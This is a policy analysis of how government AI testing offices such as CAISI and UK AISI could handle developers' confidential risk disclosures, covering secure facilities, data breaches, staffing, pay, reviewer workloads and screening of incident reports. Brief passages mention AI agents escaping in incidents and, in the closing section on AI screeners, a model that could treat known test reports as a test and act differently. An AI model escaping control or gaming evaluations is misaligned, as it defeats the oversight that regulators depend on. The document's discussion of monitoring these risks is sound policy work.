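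Some questions are too sensitive to send to a company. A test of whether a model can help design a nuclear weapon may contain classified facts, in which case the testers need security clearances and the test must run on classified systems. CAISI's May 2026 agreements allow for such testing. Trump's June order went further by calling for a classified process to measure models' hacking abilities, in which the director of the National Security Agency decides which models cross the threshold. Agencies are to share the assessments with developers "as appropriate", so an engineer without a clearance may learn that a model crossed the threshold but not which test it failed.

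Clearances and classified rooms take a long time to arrange. An office that starts after receiving a two-week warning will be too late.

The most demanding disclosure is a copy of the model's weights. Testers who have them can retrain the model to remove its refusals or study its internal workings. But a hostile intelligence service would want to steal that copy. One alternative is to test the weights on the developer's own machines, which avoids creating a second copy but means relying on computers that the company controls. The Commission can demand access as deep as the developer's employees have.

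### What a secure facility costs

The Federation of American Scientists' *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security* proposes an enlarged CAISI that could hold model weights itself. The memo estimates the set-up cost at $155–275 million, excluding running costs. CAISI's annual budget in mid-2025 was $10 million.

The set-up money would cover the launch of the whole enlarged centre, including its specialist staff. The centre's main equipment would be a computing facility isolated from outside networks and built to "Security Level 5", the highest level in the research organisation RAND's scheme. A facility at that level should withstand attacks by the most capable states. Less sensitive tests would run on computers at the Department of Energy's national laboratories.

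The facility would need relatively few chips. The memo cites an estimate of 128 to 512 advanced processors, compared with 16,000 for training one of Meta's Llama models. At an assumed $40,000 each, 512 processors would cost about $20 million, a small part of even the lower set-up figure. Security would be harder. The memo cites the consultancy Gladstone AI's judgement that neither existing data centres nor AI companies are secure enough to stop a determined state, so building the facility would require new research as well as construction.

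That makes the estimate uncertain. It is also well below the $400–600 million the memo gives for a standard Department of Energy supercomputing facility, although those facilities house far larger machines. On the memo's timetable, construction would not begin until 12 to 18 months after the start. The Federation concludes that the centre would need such a facility to host weights without an unacceptable risk of theft. For a government with less money, API access and visits to the developer are the realistic options.

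### When a government loses companies' data

A breach at a regulator can lead companies to restrict how they share information with it, as two large US banks did. Hackers broke into the email system of the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises large US banks, and gained access to more than 150,000 emails from June 2023, according to Finextra's *Major US banks dial down information sharing with OCC after email hack*. The emails included highly sensitive information about banks' finances. Bloomberg Law's *JPMorgan, BNY Limit Information Sharing With OCC After Hack* (2025) reported that JPMorgan Chase and Bank of New York Mellon stopped sending the agency information electronically.

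Citi made no such change, because it had not been sending classified information by email, a source told Banking Dive. Many banks learned of the breach from the press, and the OCC's slow communication eroded their trust, according to S&P Global. A developer negotiating with a government would be wise to ask for a secure channel and a deadline for the government to notify it of any breach.

Some of these banks held back information even though the OCC has legal power over them. A developer that shares voluntarily is free to stop. Before the latest government breaches, the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, predicted that voluntary sharing would not be enough as transparency became more costly for companies (CNAS, 2025).

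In November 2026, hackers got into an unclassified system used by the CIA and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (DiMolfetta, 2026, *CIA, ODNI unclassified intelligence system hacked*). One source said that classified systems were unaffected, which is some support for keeping the most sensitive material on separate networks. In December, Canada confirmed the theft of data from government networks in an attack affecting about 125,000 documents (SecurityWeek, 2026, *Canada Confirms Government Data Stolen in Cyberattack*). These breaches concern government networks in general rather than AI developers' files, but they will not reassure developers who are asked to share confidential material. Former officials also warned in August that old systems, contractors and agencies' own use of AI could let AI agents into federal networks by accident (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Federal systems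 increasingly likely to face accidental AI breach after Hugging Face*).

### How many people should read it

Letting fewer people see the material is the obvious response to these breaches, but it also leaves fewer people who might notice a missing test or a faulty calculation.

Giving a confidential report to more readers raises both the chance that someone spots a serious problem in it and the chance that it leaks. Suppose, for illustration, that the report contains such a problem, and that each reader has a 20 per cent chance of spotting it and a 0.5 per cent chance of causing a leak, through indiscretion or a hacked account. If the readers are independent, the chance that at least one of *n* readers spots the problem is 1 − 0.8ⁿ, and the chance of at least one leak is 1 − 0.995ⁿ.

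| Readers | Chance that someone spots the problem | Chance of a leak |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 67% | 2.5% |
| 10 | 89% | 4.9% |
| 20 | 99% | 9.5% |
| 40 | More than 99.9% | 18% |

Going from five readers to ten adds 22 percentage points to the chance of finding the problem and about 2 points to the chance of a leak. Going from 20 to 40 adds almost nothing to the chance of finding the problem and nearly doubles the chance of a leak. The best number of readers is 17 if a leak and a missed problem would do equal harm, and seven if a leak would do ten times as much harm. On these numbers, even very dangerous material should have more than the two or three readers that a cautious security officer might allow.

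Readers with the same training tend to miss the same things, so their errors are not independent. Twenty hacking specialists may all overlook an error in the biology. The mix of readers therefore matters as much as the number, and the rules on who qualifies make a good mix harder to assemble. Clearance requirements exclude many foreign researchers. The European Commission wants members of its scientific panel to be independent of every AI provider, and when it appoints outside evaluators, it must consider their contracts with providers over at least the previous 12 months. The Commission's precautions against bias are sensible, but many of the people who best understand frontier models have recently worked for the companies that build them.

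Officials can ease the trade-off by limiting how much of the material each group sees. In the two-week case, perhaps seven people would read everything, including any working attack the company describes. Another dozen could check the test design and the statistics in a version without the attack details, and power grid operators would need only a description of what to defend against. One of the technical readers has to prepare the shorter version, because a lawyer cutting dangerous passages could easily cut the sentence that shows the safeguards were never tested.

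## Staff, pay and budgets

The reading plan for the two-week case needs about 19 people, and CAISI would struggle to supply them. It has only 20 to 30 full-time employees, according to *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government*, a paper from the Trump-allied America First Policy Institute. These employees also work on standards, study Chinese models and answer requests from other agencies.

### The budgets and headcounts of CAISI and UK AISI

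Published figures for CAISI's budget differ mainly because some include a loan. Congress gave the centre up to $10 million for the 2026 fiscal year, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). A November Associated Press story that ABC News carried also used $10 million. Transformer's figure is about $15 million because it adds half of a $10 million loan from the Technology Modernization Fund, which finances upgrades to government technology. The loan covered only fiscal years 2025 and 2026, so $10 million is the better guide to the current budget.

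UK AISI receives £66 million a year, according to its website. That is about $89 million at the exchange rate used in Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*, which gave £120 million as $161 million in October 2026. It is roughly nine times the $10 million figure for CAISI's budget and six times the $15 million figure. The Associated Press puts CAISI's budget at about an eighth of the British one, and Transformer puts UK AISI's at almost six times the American one, so the two accounts broadly agree.

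The America First Policy Institute writes that CAISI has no regular annual appropriation and has received $30 million since its founding. But Roll Call and the Institute for Progress (IFP), another think tank, report an appropriation for 2026, so the claim about appropriations seems to be out of date.

The gap between the two institutes will probably widen. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) promises UK AISI an additional £120 million but does not specify the period. Spread over four years, the money would raise the institute's annual budget by 45 per cent. The institute also has priority access to Britain's public supercomputers.

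UK AISI has more than 100 technical staff, according to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Annual Report and Accounts 2025–26* (2026). This is consistent with Transformer's estimate that UK AISI has over three times as many staff as CAISI. The ratio may be higher, because the figure of 100 excludes policy and operations staff.

### The skills a review needs

In the two-week case, machine learning engineers would start by getting the model to perform at its best. They would write the software that lets it use tools and work through long tasks, and try several versions, because a poor set-up can make a dangerous model look harmless. IFP points out that evaluators must also read hundreds of pages of a model's reasoning to see whether the model failed a question or the question was faulty.

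Cybersecurity specialists judge whether an attack that worked in the test would work on a defended network, and how long a human team would need to carry out the same attack. If the warning concerns weapons, biologists and chemists check whether the model's advice is correct and adds much to what a textbook contains. Statisticians and measurement scientists check whether a test measures what its name suggests and whether a difference between two scores could be due to chance.

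Lawyers work out what the office may demand and which passages it may show to a power company. Intelligence analysts look at who would use the capability and whether foreign models already have it. If a rival state's model can already carry out the same attack, delaying the release would achieve much less.

NIST's *Careers at CAISI* describes six teams, covering agent security, real-world measurement, chemistry and biology, cyberattacks, frontier models in general, and partnerships. None is a legal or intelligence team, so CAISI presumably relies on others in government for legal and intelligence work. In the Federation of American Scientists' plan for an enlarged centre, 40 to 60 per cent of staff would do technical research and 25 to 35 per cent would work on security, including simulated attacks. Most of the rest would be policy and support staff, including lawyers.

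### Pay, hiring and clearances

In 2025 the highest salary on the General Schedule, the pay scale for most US federal employees, was $195,200. The America First Policy Institute puts the median for software engineers in the AI industry above $500,000, and Meta has reportedly offered individual researchers packages worth up to $1.5 billion. Government recruits may also have to sell most of their shares in technology companies.

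UK AISI offers most technical recruits between £65,000 and £145,000, according to its *Expression of Interest* advert for research scientists and engineers. At the October exchange rate, £145,000 is about $195,000, almost exactly the American salary cap. Higher salaries therefore do not explain why the British institute is so much bigger.

The British pay scheme adds a technical allowance to an ordinary civil service salary. At the top level, the base salary is £74,605 and the allowance is £70,395, so the government can pay an engineer nearly twice the base without raising anyone else's pay. The employer's pension contribution of 28.97 per cent applies only to the base.

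US agencies can offer bonuses of up to 25 per cent of salary, or 50 per cent with approval from the Office of Personnel Management, the government's central personnel agency. But salary and bonuses together normally cannot exceed $250,600, which is half the industry median. The Office can lift that limit for posts it considers critical, and NIST can use special pay scales for senior scientists.

Ordinary federal hiring is slow because the law prescribes how agencies rank and select candidates. Until 2028, agencies can use "direct-hire authority" to skip most of these steps for technical AI posts. UK AISI hires much as a company does, with one or two skills tests and two to four interviews.

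Security vetting restricts government hiring more than most private hiring. According to the AI Security Institute's careers page, the two more common British clearances usually require at least two years of recent residence in the country, and the highest, Developed Vetting, requires ten or more. A developer can hire a researcher who has just arrived. The institute can hire technical staff of almost any nationality and sponsor their visas, but not for every job. IT Jobs Watch's copy of an advert for the institute's chemical and biological team, *Research Scientist*, asks for people who can pass Developed Vetting, which is "largely restricted to UK nationals".

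CAISI employs only US citizens. The America First Policy Institute believes that most staff at AI developers are foreign nationals. If that is right, CAISI cannot hire most of the people who have built frontier models.

Pay and citizenship matter only when there are jobs to fill. In March, Smith (2026) reported in *NIST's CAISI Seeks Partners to Advance AI Action Plan Priorities* that the centre was inviting AI experts to express interest in working there. By 30 September, all six of its teams were marked "not hiring at this time", although the Associated Press reports that staff had been leaving. UK AISI's careers page has also shown no open technical posts, though the institute was collecting names for future ones.

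### Secondments, fellowships and contractors

A government that can't hire enough staff can borrow them from other organisations. Under the US Intergovernmental Personnel Act, universities, nonprofits and federally funded research centres can lend staff to an agency and share the cost. Other agencies can lend staff too. The US Tech Force, announced in December 2025, is meant to place 1,000 technologists in agencies for one or two years at a time. More than 35,000 people expressed interest in its first month. The America First Policy Institute wants CAISI to get preferential access to the Tech Force's technologists.

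The think tank also proposes a reserve of experts who would work for the government for up to 130 days a year and keep their private-sector jobs. This could work well for many technical projects, but it suits confidential disclosures badly, because someone who spends the rest of the year at Google DeepMind could not reasonably read OpenAI's risk report.

Short terms are also a problem. A one-year fellow may spend several months getting a clearance and learning the tests, then leave just as she becomes useful. UK AISI has asked cyber researchers to stay for at least two years, according to Tech Nation's *Cyber Security researcher*. IFP regards borrowed staff as a stopgap that would not be enough even for a small version of CAISI.

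Contractors are most useful for work that does not require the confidential file, such as writing test questions or building practice networks for a model to attack.

### Reviewers who used to work for developers

Both institutes have senior staff who used to work for AI developers. Jade Leung, UK AISI's chief technology officer, led the governance team at OpenAI. Paul Christiano, whom Transformer names as CAISI's head of AI safety, led OpenAI's work on alignment, which aims to make models behave as their developers intend.

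A reviewer might go easy on her former colleagues, or on a company she hopes to join next. Even a fair reviewer may have absorbed her former employer's view of what a good test looks like and miss what that view leaves out.

The usual reply is that few others have the expertise, and I think this is largely right. As IFP notes, competition keeps much of the knowledge about frontier models inside the companies. A former employee would notice at once if a report omitted a test the developer always runs, but a professor who has never seen an internal evaluation may not. The shortage of experts justifies hiring former employees, but not letting them review their old employer alone. An office can make them sell their shares, keep them away from that company's files for a year or two, and pair them with a colleague from a university.

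These precautions can leave a small office short of staff. If CAISI had four cyber specialists and two had come from the company in the two-week case, half the team would have to sit out the review. Past employment can also end a government career for political reasons. The White House removed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, after four days as CAISI's director, partly because of the administration's hostility to Anthropic, according to Transformer.

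Gifts from developers can create a similar conflict. HM Treasury announced that OpenAI and Anthropic will give Britain's new AI Biosecurity Lab up to £200 million in credits for using AI models. The lab is separate from UK AISI, but the same government accepts the credits and tests those companies' models.

### How many people the reviews would take

The number of reviewers depends on how many models arrive and how much work each one takes:

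reviewers = (developers × releases a year × risk areas × person-days per area) ÷ working days a year

For illustration, assume that five developers, the number known to have signed testing agreements with CAISI, each release six models a year. Every model needs a review in four areas: cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, loss of human control, and the strength of its safeguards. Each area takes 30 person-days, or three people for two working weeks. A reviewer has 200 days a year for this work after leave, training and meetings. The reviews would take 5 × 6 × 4 × 30 = 3,600 person-days a year, which requires 18 reviewers.

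People other than the reviewers have to build the tests. IFP's budget for a well-funded CAISI allocates $24.6 million to developing tests and standards and $13.7 million to running tests and monitoring AI. If staff were split in the same proportion, 18 reviewers would need about 32 test builders, for a technical staff of 50. IFP expects a good test to last many years, which seems optimistic given how quickly earlier tests have become too easy for new models. Even so, additional model releases should increase the need for reviewers more than the need for test builders.

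Six releases a year is too low an estimate for at least one company. Google DeepMind released four models in seven weeks in the autumn of 2026, as the testing firm Artificial Analysis noted in November, a pace of about 30 a year. The table shows how faster releases change the result if the number of test builders stays at 32. The costs are based on IFP's figure of about $350,000 a year for each post, with one support post for every eight technical ones, and include IFP's allowances for overheads, contracts and computing.

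| Release pace | Models a year | Reviewers | All technical staff | Cost a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six from each of five developers | 30 | 18 | 50 | $26 million |
| 30 from Google DeepMind, six from each of the others | 54 | 32 | 64 | $33 million |
| 30 from each developer, with full reviews for only six | 150 | 36 | 68 | $35 million |
| 30 from each developer, all with full reviews | 150 | 90 | 122 | $62 million |

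If six of a developer's 30 models get a full review and the other 24 get a check that takes a quarter of the time, the number of reviewers needed falls from 90 to 36. This is probably the most realistic approach, since many releases are cheaper or slightly improved versions of an existing model. It only works if someone can tell early which models need the full review.

Annual averages don't show how many staff an office needs in its busiest weeks. A full review of one model takes 120 person-days, so an office that has to finish in two weeks needs 12 people working on it full time. If three developers plan releases for the same two weeks, the office needs 36 people, which is more than CAISI's entire staff.

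The figure of 30 person-days is the least certain assumption. CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026. If it averaged 20 staff over two years, and they spent half their time on evaluations, each evaluation took about 100 person-days, close to the 120 assumed here. But some of those evaluations may have covered only one risk area. UK AISI had tested just over 30 models by its department's July report, with a much larger staff, many of whom do research instead. A thorough review may therefore take considerably more than 120 person-days, although automated testing could reduce that.

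### What the funding proposals would buy

The proposals for CAISI's annual budget range from $20 million to $155 million.

| Proposal | Amount a year | What it would pay for |
|---|---|---|
| House bill to write CAISI into law | $20 million, 2027–2032 | Roughly the centre's present work |
| IFP's "limited" plan | $26 million | Basic tests and standards |
| President's budget request for 2027 | $27 million | Faster tests of frontier models, more study of Chinese ones |
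| America First Policy Institute | $50–100 million | More staff and regular reports on foreign competition |
| IFP's "equipped" plan | $84 million | All of CAISI's readiness tasks in the White House's AI Action Plan |
| Amendment to the House bill, withdrawn | $100 million | All the duties in the bill |
| Federation of American Scientists | $67–155 million, plus set-up costs | 80 to 150 technical staff, safety research and emergency advice to the president |

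The cheapest option in the workload table costs $26 million, the same as IFP's limited plan. The figures match partly because the calculation uses IFP's costs, but the smaller proposals would still cover little. The $26 million would pay for reviews of five American developers at the slowest pace, with no money left for Chinese models or emergencies. On the same assumptions, $20 million would pay for about 39 technical staff, 11 fewer than the slowest pace requires.

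The larger plans differ mostly in the jobs they give the centre. IFP's plan includes international standards work and help for companies. The Federation of American Scientists wants a centre that can warn the president directly, do its own safety research and hold model weights. A government that only wants to use confidential disclosures well could leave out much of this and still need considerably more resources than CAISI has.

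The House bill would authorise $20 million, less than the president requested. The House Science Committee approved it unanimously in June 2026, although its sponsor, Representative Jay Obernolte, called the amount "insufficient". He offered and then withdrew two amendments, one to authorise $100 million and another to remove the bill's cap on how many "critical technical experts" CAISI can hire. Transformer attributes the lower figure to a procedural rule that stops such bills from exceeding a ceiling set by the House Appropriations Committee. Even if the bill passes, Congress would still have to appropriate the money, because an authorisation only permits spending.

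Support for increasing CAISI's funding extends beyond Congress. The White House's science policy director told lawmakers that CAISI would benefit from more resources, according to FedScoop's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation*. OpenAI, whose models CAISI tests, has also asked policymakers to give the centre more money.

### Whether money would help without authority

Transformer doubts that a bigger budget would be enough. CAISI appears to have tested one of Anthropic's models days before the Commerce Department forced it off the market in June, yet its results seem to have had little influence on that decision. With three times the staff, CAISI might have produced a better analysis, but the same officials might still have ignored it. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI expects that $20 million a year would let CAISI do its present work "a little bit better, and a little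 bit more".

UK AISI complicates this argument because it has influence without legal powers. Some of that influence comes from its links to ministers, as Leung is also the prime minister's AI adviser, but some comes from the staff it had the money to hire. With more money, CAISI could also hire more staff, and developers could fix the flaws those staff found whether or not the White House took an interest.

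CAISI would also need staff to use any new authority. A draft bill by Obernolte and Lori Trahan would have it license the private auditors who check frontier models, but it would struggle to judge auditors who know more about the models than its own employees do. The more modest House bill would give the centre a legal basis and order a study of whether to move it out of NIST and give it more powers. Transformer suggests the added stability might help the centre attract talent, but that will make no difference until its teams start hiring again.

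## Sorting and reading disclosures without being overwhelmed

Even an office with enough reviewers has to decide what they read first. The few pages in the two-week case might arrive on the same morning as a 200-page risk report, three incident reports and another developer's quarterly summary, and someone has to notice quickly that the shortest document is the urgent one.

### Why readers need to know the subject already

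Management scholars have studied a similar problem in companies. *Absorptive Capacity* (Cohen and Levinthal, 1990) defines its title term as a company's ability to "recognize the value of new, external information, assimilate it, and apply it" to commercial ends, and argues that this ability depends largely on what the staff already know. It cites an experiment in which students who already knew Pascal learned LISP much more effectively than students learning LISP as their first programming language, partly because the Pascal students already understood the concepts behind it. In the same way, an official who has run hacking tests will notice when a developer reports a success rate without giving the number of attempts.

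Many organisations rely on a gatekeeper, someone who follows outside developments and explains them to colleagues. Cohen and Levinthal warn that one good gatekeeper may not be enough, because the colleagues need some background to understand the explanation. In a fast-moving field it is also hard to know in advance who will need which information. They recommend a staff whose knowledge overlaps only partly. In a testing office, the biologist and the cyber specialist should both understand how an evaluation works, but neither has to master the other's subject.

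Hiring experts or consultants helps less than one might expect, because newcomers don't know the organisation's needs and routines. A consultant might understand a risk report but not know that the health ministry is about to buy the model it describes. An organisation that stops investing in a fast-moving field may never catch up, because its staff no longer recognise the developments that would justify investing again. Cohen and Levinthal call this "lockout".

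Much of this applies to governments. Companies that do their own research are better at using other people's, so government testers have good reason to do some research even when reviews are waiting. But the theory grew out of studies of firms. A firm can choose which outside knowledge to look for, and its sales eventually give it some idea of whether it chose well. A government office has to deal with what developers send, and the developers care how officials interpret it. The office may also never find out if it has overlooked something.

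Zahra and George (2002), in an article also called *Absorptive capacity*, separated a firm's potential capacity from its realised capacity. Potential capacity is the ability to acquire and understand information. Realised capacity is the ability to combine that information with what the firm already knows and use it. Jimenez-Barrionuevo, Garcia-Morales and Molina (2011) point out in *Validation of an instrument to measure absorptive capacity* that a firm can be good at the first and bad at the second.

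Suppose an office receives a report on a model's safeguards, and staff work out that the developer tested the safeguards only in English. So far the office has shown potential capacity. It realises that capacity if someone connects the gap in testing with a colleague's finding that the model is just as capable in Russian, and the office asks for more tests. The number of reports staff have opened would not show whether the office had taken this second step.

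### When length costs the sender nothing

Even knowledgeable readers can receive more than they can absorb. In *Administrative Law, Filter Failure, and Information Capture*, Wagner (2010) studied how the US Environmental Protection Agency writes rules on pollution and toxic substances. Companies and campaigners can send the agency as much material as they like, and the agency has to consider all of it. The senders do none of the work of reading it, and they have a legal reason to include every argument because they may later want to challenge the rule in court. Wagner calls this lack of pressure to send less "filter failure", a term borrowed from the writer Clay Shirky.

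The result can be "information capture", in which whoever has the resources to produce and process the most material dominates the decision. Smaller groups drop out because they can't keep up, and the agency loses the opponents who would have told it which points were weak. This can happen without anyone intending it, because even officials who firmly resist industry pressure can run out of time to read everything.

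Appeal courts avoid much of the problem by limiting the length of briefs. Wagner quotes a trade association whose dispute with the agency had filled about a foot and a half of shelf space. Its lawyers cut the case to 100 pages to meet the court's limit, and the association admitted that "we were just whining" on some of the points they dropped.

Wagner's agency at least started with opponents, whereas no rival or campaigner can read a confidential risk report and show officials which pages matter. But an AI safety institute writing a testing agreement has more freedom than an agency making rules, so it can ask for ten pages of a 200-page report and decline to read the rest.

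### When penalties produce too many reports

Fines can cause a different kind of overload, in which each report is short but there are far too many. *A Theory of “Crying Wolf”* (Takáts 2006; final version published in a journal in 2011) models this for money laundering. US banks must send the government a suspicious activity report when they suspect a transaction is criminal. The government can fine a bank for failing to report a transaction that turns out to be laundering, but it does not fine banks for reporting innocent customers.

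In the model, a transaction is criminal with probability α. If the bank pays to monitor it, the bank receives a signal, "suspicious" or "harmless", that is right with probability δ. Filing a report costs the bank *c*. The government sees only whether the bank filed, and decides how hard to investigate. Investigating an unreported transaction reveals the truth with probability *I*, and the bank pays a fine *F* if the government finds that the transaction was criminal.

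A bank that has seen a "harmless" signal still can't be certain. The chance that the transaction is criminal anyway is

β = α(1 − δ) ÷ (α + δ − 2αδ)

A bank saves money by reporting a transaction if the expected fine for not reporting it is larger than the cost of filing, or β × *I* × *F* > *c*. Once the fine is high enough for this to hold for every transaction, the bank reports everything. The government then can't use the reports to tell which transactions are suspicious, and prosecutions fall to the level they would have reached with no reports. Society is worse off than with no reporting, because banks have paid to monitor and file.

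The same arithmetic applies to an AI developer deciding whether to report an incident. Suppose 1 per cent of incidents are serious, and the developer's staff correctly judge nine in ten serious incidents and nine in ten harmless ones. An incident they consider harmless then has a 1 in 892 chance of being serious. If the regulator would discover a fifth of the serious incidents that go unreported, the expected fine for not reporting it is *F* ÷ 4,460, where *F* is the fine for failing to report a serious incident.

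At California's maximum of $1 million, the expected fine is about $224. A report that a lawyer has to check probably costs more than that, so California's fine would not lead the developer to report everything. The EU's maximum is at least €15 million, which raises the expected fine to about €3,400 and could make reporting everything worthwhile. Regulators rarely impose the maximum, so the actual incentive would be weaker. But if AI models can draft an acceptable report for a few dollars, even a modest fine would be enough. Takáts predicted that technology would cause this problem by making reports cheaper.

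Takáts's remedies are lower fines, a fee for each report, and a period without fines for banks that report well. He also concludes that fines should fall as the crime becomes more harmful, because the government will then investigate more and the expected fine will rise anyway. This advice suits banks better than developers. Takáts treats a bank as an honest informant about its customers, whereas a developer reports on itself and may have a great deal to hide. A regulator that cut its fines for developers might therefore receive fewer false alarms but also fewer admissions of real problems.

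The American evidence fits the model without proving it. Fines had been rising since 1996. Banks' filings grew by about 20,000 a year from 1997 to 2000 and by about 45,000 a year from 2001 to 2004, while prosecutions for money laundering peaked in 1999 and then declined. But prosecutors may have had other reasons to bring fewer cases. *The impact of anti money laundering oversight on banks' suspicious transaction reporting* (Gara, Manaresi and colleagues, 2019) compared Italian banks before and after inspections. Inspected banks filed more reports, and the increase was not limited to poor ones, so pressure to report can evidently bring in useful information as well as noise. A later Italian study, *Are Bankers "Crying Wolf"?* (dalla Pellegrina, Di Maio and colleagues, 2022), describes a possible trade-off in which a system that makes fewer errors also deters less crime.

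### What happens to 4.8 million reports a year

American financial institutions filed 4.8 million suspicious activity reports in fiscal year 2025, up from 4.3 million three years earlier, according to FinCEN's *Year in Review for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026). FinCEN, the Treasury bureau that collects them, received about 13,000 a day. It also received 21.5 million currency transaction reports, which banks must file for cash transactions above $10,000 whether or not they look suspicious.

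There is no good figure for how many suspicious activity reports are used. *Bank Secrecy Act* (2022), by Congress's audit office, GAO, explains that law enforcement agencies usually do not track how useful the reports are, so FinCEN cannot tell banks which ones helped. Agencies used FinCEN's search portal to open about 5.4 per cent of the currency transaction reports filed between 2014 and 2023, according to regreport.info's *Report recommends raising threshold for filing cash transaction reports* (2024), which summarises another GAO study.

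That percentage probably understates the use of the reports. In 2025 about 96 per cent of the 63.9 million searches of FinCEN's data ran through agencies' own systems rather than the portal. However, a search may find nothing or return a report that nobody reads. FinCEN's staff produced about 540 analytical reports that year, one for every 8,900 suspicious activity reports.

The best evidence of use comes from the criminal investigators of the Internal Revenue Service, the US tax authority. In 88.6 per cent of the cases they opened in 2025, a bank or other business had filed at least one report connected with the main suspect. But only 11.7 per cent of their investigations began with a report, so the reports mostly helped investigators who already had a name to search for. FinCEN also cites a survey in which 91 per cent of users called the data valuable, but it warns that the low response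 rate may make the results less useful.

An AI regulator should want an archive that officials can search after something has gone wrong. After a new break-in, they could look for earlier cases in which agents had escaped in the same way. But the official in the two-week case has no suspect's name to search for, so she needs a system that brings the warning to her attention when it arrives. Money-laundering reports are much weaker evidence that a government can build such a system than that it can build a useful archive.

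### Sorting 2,000 reports

Suppose AI developers start to report everything, and an office receives 2,000 incident reports in a year, of which 20 are serious. One official screens each report and either marks it for full reading or sets it aside. The official catches 90 per cent of the serious reports and wrongly marks 10 per cent of the others. That leaves 216 reports to read in full, of which 18 are serious and 198 are ordinary. The other two serious reports are set aside, and nobody opens them again.

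Only one marked file in twelve is serious, even though the screener is good, because ordinary reports are so much more common than serious ones. Readers worn down by false alarms may give a serious file less attention than it deserves. If the office has time to read only 100 of the 216 marked files, chosen at random, it will find about eight of the 20 serious reports.

The table compares other arrangements. It assumes that an official can screen 20 reports a day, that a full reading takes two days and never fails, and that screeners make their mistakes independently. The higher threshold removes half the ordinary reports, along with two serious ones that looked minor to the developer.

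| Arrangement | Files read in full | Serious reports found | Serious reports missed | Person-days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One screener | 216 | 18 | 2 | 532 |
| Higher reporting threshold, one screener | 115 | 16.2 | 3.8 | 281 |
| Two screeners, either can mark a file | 396 | 19.8 | 0.2 | 992 |
| Two screeners, both must mark it | 36 | 16.2 | 3.8 | 272 |
| Two screeners, a third settles disagreements | 75 | 19.4 | 0.6 | 368 |
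| Full reading of everything | 2,000 | 20 | 0 | 4,000 |

Raising the threshold cuts the work nearly in half but almost doubles the number of serious reports missed. Requiring two screeners to agree takes about as much work as raising the threshold and misses as many serious reports. On these numbers, using two screeners is the better choice because the office still holds all 2,000 reports and can search them later.

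Adding a third screener to settle disagreements looks better still. Compared with a single screener, it takes less total time, because it spares the office about 140 pointless full readings, and it misses fewer than a third as many serious reports. This advantage depends on the screeners making mistakes independently. If a developer describes a serious incident so blandly that anyone would be fooled, three screeners will set it aside just as one would. The office should therefore choose screeners with different backgrounds and keep them from seeing each other's marks.

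### What each remedy loses

Thresholds are the crudest way to reduce the number of reports officials must read. The $10,000 threshold for cash reports dates from 1972. GAO calculated that adjusting it for inflation, to about $73,000, would have cut filings by at least 90 per cent a year. It concluded that having fewer unused reports need not make the system less useful to the police. AI incidents, however, have no common scale like dollars. A threshold based on deaths or damage excludes near misses, which is why California's law did not cover the Hugging Face break-in. Any known threshold also encourages evasion. Money launderers split large deposits into small ones, and a developer could describe one long incident as several minor ones.

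A fixed template puts the same fact in the same place, so a reader can compare two developers or notice an empty box. The EU already uses templates for some of its AI documentation. But whoever designs the form has to guess what will matter. A form from 2024 would probably have asked about harmful answers to users and left little room for agents attacking another company's servers. Forms also tend to grow, and GAO found that some boxes on the cash report were rarely used. Ending the form with an open question about anything important it did not cover would catch some of what the template misses.

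Requiring short summaries, like limiting the length of legal briefs, leaves the people who know the material best to select what matters. A developer might send five pages of conclusions, each citing evidence in an annex. But it could truthfully report nine successful tests of a safeguard in the summary and leave the failed one to page 83 of the annex. The office can require the summary to list every failed or abandoned test, and can read a few annexes in full each year without saying in advance which ones.

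Urgency tiers let an office answer some reports within hours and leave others for weeks. California does a simple version of this with separate deadlines of 24 hours and 15 days. Companies have to choose a tier before they have investigated, so they may choose wrongly. If the office punishes them for choosing too low a tier, they will mark everything urgent, and the office will face the problem Takáts describes, where excessive reporting makes the important reports hard to identify. Without any penalty, though, some companies will hide bad news in the lowest tier.

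Tiers let a developer send 2,000 reports and still show which 50 worry its staff most. In Takáts's model, a bank can only report or not report, so the government loses the bank's judgement once the bank reports everything. The office would need to promise not to punish a developer for an honest ranking that turned out to be wrong, and to check occasionally whether low-ranked reports were ranked correctly.

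Requiring developers to report only changes would save the most time on documents that arrive every few months and mostly repeat the previous edition. The risk is that gradual deterioration could go unreported. If developers had to mention only changes of 5 per cent or more in a model's success rate at some attack, the rate could grow by just under 5 per cent each quarter and rise by nearly 80 per cent in three years without appearing in any report. New staff would also have no complete document to start from. A full report once a year would fix both problems, but would save less time.

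Feedback may help more than any of these rules, and it is much easier to give to AI developers than to banks. FinCEN deals with about 335,000 filers, although ten of them sent about 45 per cent of suspicious activity reports in the 2024 fiscal year, according to FinCEN (2025). An AI office deals with perhaps a dozen frontier developers, so it can phone one and explain, for example, which two of last month's 40 reports were useful and why.

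The government should judge disclosures by their content rather than their number. Pape (2026) reported in *Fincen data shows how banks spot human smuggling* that banks and similar institutions filed about 3 per cent of the reports in FinCEN's data on human smuggling but accounted for 61 per cent of the money. The amount of money is also an imperfect measure of a report's value, because a small payment can lead investigators to a large network.

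### Using AI models as readers

An AI model can read 2,000 reports in an afternoon, so offices will be tempted to let one do the screening. Models are well suited to some of this work, such as listing a report's missing sections, finding every sentence that changed since the last edition, and flagging figures that contradict each other. An official can check each of these results in a minute or two.

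Deciding which reports matter is harder to hand over to a model, because an official cannot check the result as quickly. To find out whether the model was right to set a report aside, she would have to read it herself, which is the work the model was supposed to save her.

An office should test candidate models on its own old reports before choosing one. The test should include some badly written reports, because a model might rank a polished report above an awkward but alarming one.

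A model that screens disclosures could also get worse without anyone noticing. Suppose it normally catches 90 per cent of serious reports, but a new version catches only 55 per cent. Out of 20 serious reports, the new version would miss nine instead of two, and those nine would be among the reports that nobody reads.

An official who read 100 of the rejected reports at random would have only about a 40 per cent chance of finding even one of the nine. A better check is to mix in 20 old reports that the office already knows are serious. A good screener should mark about 18 of them and the failing one about 11, a large enough difference to notice. The office should repeat the test whenever it changes model versions, and the old reports have to look current enough that the model does not treat them as a test.

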